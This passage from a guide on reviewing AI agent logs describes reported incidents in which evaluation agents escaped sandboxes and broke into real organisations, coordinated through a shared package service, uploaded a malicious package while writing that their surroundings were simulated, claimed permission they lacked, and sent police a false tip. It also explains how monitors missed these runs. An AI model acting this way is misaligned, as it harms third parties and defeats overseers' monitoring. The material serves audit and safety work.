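| Did the logs record it? | The harness, network and production logs each have an entry | The reviewer can't rely on the missing log to show that a run held |
| Did anybody notice? | The engineer on call, whom nobody has warned, responds to an alert | The company would have evidence of a crossing but might not look at it |

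The tester records the time and run number beforehand in a sealed entry, so that nobody later mistakes the test for an incident or explains away a real incident as a test. Running one test at the start of the period and another at the end is better than running only one, although a log could still fail in between. NIST's catalogue includes an optional requirement to test monitoring tools at a frequency the organisation chooses.

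A control tests only the route it uses. Both of the company's controls passed, on Wednesday morning and Tuesday evening, but run-2247 crossed the boundary in the time between them. The controls showed that production refuses a staging credential, but they didn't test whether it refuses a valid production credential presented from a sandbox, which is how the script got in. The company needs another control for that route, using a special production login that can read only the empty table. A network rule should refuse the connection before the login is checked.

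If a network rule blocks the call, the production account never receives it, so the test doesn't check the production log. The company has to test that log separately, for example by sending a forbidden request from a machine that is allowed to connect.

### The evidence pack

A second reviewer should be able to reach the verdict again without asking the first one what happened. The agent itself can't help by repeating its work. Gruber and Hilgert point out that identical inputs need not produce identical traces, because the model, its environment and the changing context together determine which tools it uses. The second reviewer needs the original records, along with everything the first reviewer used to interpret them:

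| Item | What the second reviewer does with it |
|---|---|
| The boundary statement, inventory and approvals, in the versions that applied | Labels the destinations again |
| The list of 40 runs and the sources behind it | Looks for runs that the list omits |
| Original logs, digests and heartbeats | Checks that the records are intact and the sources were on |
| Queries, matching rules and software versions | Repeats the reconciliation |
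| The 11,990 matches and 24 leftovers, with an explanation for each leftover | Compares the results |
| Refusals, positive controls, failed queries and unresolved records | Checks that nobody dropped an inconvenient result |
| A record of everyone who handled the evidence, when and why | Traces any unexplained difference between copies |

For CloudTrail, the second reviewer can rerun AWS's own check with one command:

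```text
aws cloudtrail validate-logs \
  --trail-arn arn:aws:cloudtrail:eu-west-1:444455556666:trail/audit \
  --start-time 2026-09-30T00:00:00Z \
  --end-time 2026-10-07T00:00:00Z
```

According to AWS, the command detects changed or deleted log files and digests, but it validates only log files that a digest refers to. It ignores any extra files added to the folder, so reviewers should exclude files that no digest lists.

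NIST requires tools that summarise audit records to leave the original content and time order unchanged. The pack should also keep original entries separate from the reviewer's conclusions. Kim and colleagues make this separation in their graph. A fixed program extracts the basic records from the transcript, and a model groups and links them, which they describe as interpretation. In Dana's week, the production log has an original entry for release-bot, but the statement that run-2247 caused it is a conclusion, so the pack must cite the process, network and production entries that support it.

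*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a study of how well language models reconstruct events from agent logs, applies a similar rule: a model that names the source of a value must point to an earlier external record containing it. The study also tested adding the agent's own account of its work and found no gain. On the main question, one model scored 60 out of 64 with tools alone and 55 with the account added, while another scored 64 and 63. The agent's account still belongs in the pack, but only as a lead to check against other records.

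The same study kept its failed attempts, unresolved outcomes and readers' errors as well as its successes, and independently recomputed completed results from the evidence the models had seen. A company can do the same by asking the second reviewer to work from the original logs before reading the first reviewer's verdict. If the second reviewer finds 11,989 matches instead of 11,990, the two can look for the record on which they differ.

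### Who should be independent of whom

NIST's control AU-6 requires organisations to review audit records for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity, report the findings, and adjust the level of review when the risk changes. Each organisation decides how often to review the records and who receives the findings, according to the current text reproduced in *Audit and Accountability*, a page from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. AU-6 does not itself require an independent reviewer.

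It does refer to another control, AC-5, on the separation of duties. In its discussion of AC-5, NIST states that the staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions. An optional extension to its rules on protecting audit records gives the reason: privileged users who are themselves the subject of an audit could interfere with it or modify the records. For Dana's company, that suggests four separations:

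- Dana should not review her own agent's runs, because she set the task and approved some of the commands.
- The person who grants production access should not control the logs that record its use.
- The person who makes the positive control should not be the one expected to notice it.
- The second reviewer should not have written the first reviewer's queries, since a mistake in a query would otherwise pass through both reviews.

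Dana and Marek, who wrote the old release script, should still answer questions, but the reviewer should check what they say against the records.

A company with three engineers can't fill all these roles with different people. It can have engineers review one another's runs, send the logs to an account that no engineer can alter alone, and ask an outsider to repeat a review occasionally. NIST allows a company that can't do the review itself to authorise another organisation to do it.

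## What large reviews of agent records found and missed

Dana's reviewer had 40 runs to check. In 2026, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for runs that had reached systems they should not have, and OpenAI had to work out whether its own agents had broken into another company. Both companies have published what they found and what they missed at first.

Their environments were laboratory test environments rather than ordinary staging systems, and the companies had deliberately switched off some of the safeguards that come with their released models. In the most serious cases, the agents had been told to attack something as part of a cybersecurity exercise. The number of crossings is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent like Dana's would cross a boundary, but the problems reviewers had in finding the crossings apply more widely.

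### The runs that the July search missed

When OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, Anthropic began to review its own cybersecurity evaluations. In these capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by a partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

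The review started on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed anything, so waiting for them to complain would not have uncovered the incidents.

Anthropic's earlier routine probably wouldn't have found the runs either. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations, but generally it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. There were six such runs among 141,006, and a random sample of 1% would have had roughly a 6% chance of including any of them.

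Anthropic's July review also had a gap, which the company described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). To save time, Anthropic had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look and what to look for. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them by chance in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had previously dated the earliest incident to April.

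This looks like a mistake about which runs to examine, not a misreading of them. Reading the same transcripts more carefully would not have corrected it. It came to light because somebody had to compile the records again for a different purpose, much as Dana's reviewer found two missing runs with a second list.

In the January run, the model accidentally made its target unreachable, so it tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness kept the command from working. It tried seven more times before the session ended. A search for failed attempts to stop could have identified the run without anyone interpreting the model's reasoning. A search for expressions of doubt would have found much less. Anthropic reports that only 1% of the model's reasoning passages raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated third party, and none questioned whether it had permission.

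METR is now investigating all four incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR can look for other incidents as well as check Anthropic's reading of the known ones. The agreement also allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

### Scanning 481 million transcripts in two stages

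After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, as well as training environments, subagent logs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity.

Anthropic reviewed the transcripts in two stages because there were too many for people to read. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, that contained signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed those transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents again and, in Anthropic's words, "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

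A first stage of this kind should use little compute and should flag too much rather than too little. A web address in a transcript is weak evidence that the agent visited it, since the agent may only have read it in a file. The second stage removes such cases. People could not have done the second stage by hand, because 9.2 million transcripts at a minute each would take about 153,000 hours. If Claude had wrongly escalated one in a thousand, staff would have had to check 9,200 false alarms to find seven runs.

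Each step can lose an incident, and later steps see only what earlier ones pass on:

| Step | How it can lose an incident | Can the second-stage review repair this? |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the transcripts | A folder or a partner's system is missing from the collection | No, because the review never receives the transcript |
| Record the calls | A script makes a connection that does not appear in the transcript | Only if something else in the transcript led the first stage to flag it |
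| Flag signs of internet access | The transcript refers to the address by a variable or an internal name | No, because the review receives only flagged transcripts |
| Review the flagged transcripts | The reviewing model accepts a wrong explanation of what happened | This is the second stage's own error, and a different reviewer might catch it |

The share of incidents that a scan finds is the product of the shares that survive each step:

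```text
share found = collected × recorded and flagged × recognised
```

Suppose a company collects 98% of the relevant transcripts, the first stage flags 95% of the collected transcripts that contain an incident, and the second stage correctly identifies 90% of those. The scan would find about 84% of incidents. A perfect second stage would raise that only to 93%. These percentages are invented because Anthropic's account gives no measured miss rate for either stage of its scan.

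The best available evidence of the scan's sensitivity is that it found all four known incidents, which served as positive controls, including one that an earlier search had missed. But a method that finds only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time, so this result doesn't rule out a scan that misses about half of them. All four incidents also came from the same partner's cybersecurity exercises and involved long runs with heavy internet traffic. A single request to an unfamiliar address in the middle of a coding task would have been a harder test.

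A broad automated search of the transcripts Anthropic collected found no other break-in as serious as the four the company already knew about. That makes a large number of similar incidents unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that other runs crossed a boundary. Anthropic did not claim that it did, and a month later the company reported several less serious cases.

To get a stronger result, a team could test the first-stage filter by planting transcripts that contain internet access in forms that are hard to detect, such as an address held in a variable, and counting how many it flags. For runs that are supposed to have no internet access, checking the network log is simpler, because any outside connection from the sandbox is a fault whatever the transcript contains. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and its partner could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly.

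### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic then ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents to see which would have raised an alarm. None of the three types in the table below had been running during the exercises. The cyber classifiers block requests for offensive security work. The auto-mode classifier, which Vorwerck described, checks each action before Claude Code carries it out. The offline monitor processes transcripts later. One model flags suspicious behaviour and a second stage filters the flags.

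| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
| Auto-mode classifier | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% of actions | Denied 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have flagged the incident |
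| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | Flagged about 50% of actions | Not reported | Would probably have missed the incident |

The cyber classifiers had a perfect score, but they detect hacking in general and do not distinguish permitted targets from forbidden ones. They fired within the first 7,000 tokens, while reading the instructions, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. They would have stopped a properly contained exercise just as quickly, so Anthropic does not use them in such tests. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, many of them before the model had reached the internet.

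The auto-mode classifier did poorly on the internal research model for a related reason. It is instructed not to block intended capture-the-flag activity, and this run looked unusually like a normal exercise. A monitor can't distinguish a permitted attack from a forbidden one by the technique alone. It also needs a list of the targets in scope, which none of the prompts in these incidents included. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to state the scope in every prompt and give it to the monitor.

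The offline monitor's results matter most to a reviewer who reads transcripts. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. Throughout, it wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor classified the activity as permitted based on these statements. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

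Monitors sometimes need to see the reasoning. In the internal research model's case, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it; the harm was not obvious from the calls and results alone. The two cases are a reason to run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and to examine the agent's run if either version flags it. This would raise the number of false alarms, but three incidents are too few to show by how much.

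Anthropic also reports that its new blocking monitors, which stop a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, reliably catch these behaviours. The company built the monitors in response to the July incidents, so the test shows that it fixed a known problem, but not how well the monitors catch unfamiliar behaviour.

Reviewers can wrongly dismiss correct flags. Anthropic found examples in a separate review of the environments in which it trains models. Automated monitors had flagged some environments as faulty, but human reviewers had marked the flags as false positives, so the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. An audit of calls could similarly require a reason and supporting evidence for each dismissal, and have a second person recheck some of them.

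### What Anthropic withdrew about the models' beliefs

Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake as the offline monitor. In July the company wrote that Claude had believed the real systems it found were part of the simulation. It concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend). Its main evidence was what the models had written in their reasoning.

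In September Anthropic withdrew that confidence, writing that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now judged that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task.

In one of several experiments that led to the change, researchers showed each tool result from the Mythos 5 run, without the surrounding transcript, to a fresh copy of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three places, about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence on its own but mostly did not treat it as real during the task.

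In another experiment, the researchers edited the result that came just before the model committed to uploading the package, making the internet look more obviously real, and replayed the run from that point. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that a host was live on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

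If the stated belief had been driving the behaviour, changing the belief should have changed the behaviour. The behaviour mostly stayed the same, which is good evidence that the written explanation was incomplete. This doesn't prove that the model was lying, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. One weakness of replays is that the model continues from a history that already contains its earlier misconduct.

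The reassessment also affected the most encouraging part of the July account. The internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised that its target was real, and Anthropic had called the pattern consistent with newer models behaving better. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time. The original transcript was accurate, but it recorded one lucky outcome. A reviewer who sees an agent stop at a boundary can judge that run, but can't predict from it alone whether the agent will stop next time.

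Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. When asked during replays, the model usually agreed that the company was real but maintained that it had permission. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice in the target's output that access was not permitted cut the share of replays with any action against the company from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. For an ordinary review, this supports keeping the label on a destination separate from the rule about what a run may do there, because an agent may identify production correctly and still act as if it had permission.

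Few companies could repeat these experiments, since they require access to the model and a way to simulate its surroundings. A simpler precaution is to distinguish between what the agent wrote and what it believed when writing up a case. A transcript can prove that the agent wrote that the database was a test copy, but showing that the agent believed this takes more evidence. Reviewers can decide whether the agent crossed a boundary without establishing either.

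Even this longer investigation contained factual errors, which Anthropic corrected the day after publication. The malicious package had been available for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes. The research model had tried to enter several neighbouring systems but had entered only one, and the original text had counted the attempts as successes.

### Finding the decisive step in a long run

The Mythos 5 transcript contains 1,881 actions. The model reached the real internet at about action 30 and decided to upload the package at about action 67, but didn't publish it until about action 1,400. A reviewer reading backwards from the upload would have to go through more than 1,300 actions to find that decision.

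LEDGER, a graph tool by Kim and colleagues, could shorten that search by linking the published package to the document that suggested the idea. But the model that groups the tool's records could make the same error as the offline monitor and file the upload under "simulated exercise".

Researchers have also asked models to find the step that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked which agent and step caused each failure. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%.

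That figure is out of date, since the models behind it are several generations old. Shah and Kathrotia's records have since led to the right step in 98.3% of faulty runs. Their faults were planted, however, while Who&When used real failures. Removing the links between inputs and outputs from the records halved that result, so better records can help as much as a better model to read them. A team can start recording those links now, whichever model it later uses.

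### How OpenAI's findings stayed unconnected

Anthropic had difficulty finding a few runs among millions. OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools detected signs of trouble several times, but nobody connected these signs until other people had suffered the consequences.

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the earliest relevant activity was on 8 May, when an agent with an impossible task tried to get outside help through Artifactory, the internal service agents used to download software packages. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Within days, other agents were leaving notes for one another in Artifactory.

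| Date | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July the leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a search for open network ports, which responders traced to an evaluation called ExploitGym and to the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
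| 5 July | An alert followed the package service's failure, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI took the service offline, kept its storage and revoked the agents' credentials; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual identity-related calls linked to the package service | OpenAI saw no connection with Hugging Face at first |
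| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company | The two companies compared their findings |

About eight weeks passed between the first observation and the recognition that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The responders who handled it already knew which evaluation was involved and that agents were using the package service to communicate. ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, so a search for open ports may have looked to them like a normal part of the test. The auto-mode classifier had a similar problem with Anthropic's research model.

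Each alert also had its own plausible explanation: a noisy evaluation, a failed service, some odd identity calls. All of them involved the package service, and two also involved ExploitGym. If responders had kept one list of open findings, searchable by service, credential and evaluation, the person handling the July outage could have quickly found the June alert and the May observation. This is easier to say with hindsight, because a service that every agent uses will also appear in many harmless alerts. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

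Many of the research workloads were designed to use the same credential for the package service, and the agents could write their first notes with it without exploiting a security flaw. As with any shared service account, the log presumably would not have shown which run wrote a note. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July.

Communication between runs also invalidates most reviews' assumption that one run's records explain what it did. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board for others. On 19 July agents in a separate evaluation, using a different model, regained administrator access with secrets that earlier runs had left in the package service. A transcript might show where a run picked up a credential but not how the credential got there. The reviewer has to trace it from run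 to run, which requires the contents of the shared storage as well as the transcripts. According to METR's August 2026 report on the incident, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI and Hugging Face finally found the connection by comparing what each company had found. OpenAI's responders had preserved files from an outside account that the agents used for storage, and the files contained Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials in response to its own incident. It had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. Some Hugging Face credentials were already public, so one match could have been a coincidence, but three matches were hard to explain without a connection.

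If OpenAI had deleted the agents' files before investigating, it would have lost the evidence that linked the two cases. The outcome also depended on what each company asked. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to find out whether it was a victim. Three days later, OpenAI had the credentials and could ask whether it was the source.

### A permitted website and a false police tip

In all these incidents, the destination was the main clue that something had gone wrong. A case Anthropic disclosed on 9 October shows what a reviewer misses by checking only destinations.

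On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, with a form for tips. The model submitted a message in which it claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal, the page did not describe a suspect. The police department said the message was flagged as spam and never reached its Real-Time Crime Center.

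The model was allowed to visit the page. Press accounts differ slightly on what its instructions prohibited. Search Engine Journal mentions logging in and sharing personal information, while Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* mentions creating accounts and submitting destructive content. They agree that the instructions did not explicitly prohibit submitting a form.

A reviewer's label for this call depends on how the company wrote the boundary. Suppose the boundary lists the permitted operations and forbids everything else, as the labelling rule for Dana's runs does. If reading web pages is permitted but submitting to them is not listed, the submission is a crossing. If the boundary lists only prohibitions, the call is allowed. Most people would agree that an agent should not send the police an invented sighting, but under the second type of rule the reviewer can report the harm and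 still be unable to show that the run broke its boundary.

A filter for signs of internet access doesn't help here either, because these tasks took place on live websites and it would flag nearly every transcript. A more useful search would look for requests that send something, such as form submissions, uploads and messages, and compare their content with the task. It would still return many harmless results, since ordinary search boxes are also forms.

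Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the police tip with other cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The report's other categories are running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in a web-fetching tool. The company considers all of these much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

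Some of the form cases depended on what the agent expected a click to do. Search Engine Journal reports that in another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. A record of the click alone would not show that the form had gone through. The reviewer would need the page that came back or the receiving organisation's record.

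Anthropic found the police tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police in the week of the announcement. The department called the delay "unacceptable". The model had left the optional name and contact fields blank, so the department could hardly have traced the message itself, and the sender's records were the practical way to identify the source.

The company has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch this kind of behaviour. In testing, the new measures blocked every reported case, but the company expects to disclose more cases as it scans further transcripts, including those from its own staff's use of Claude.
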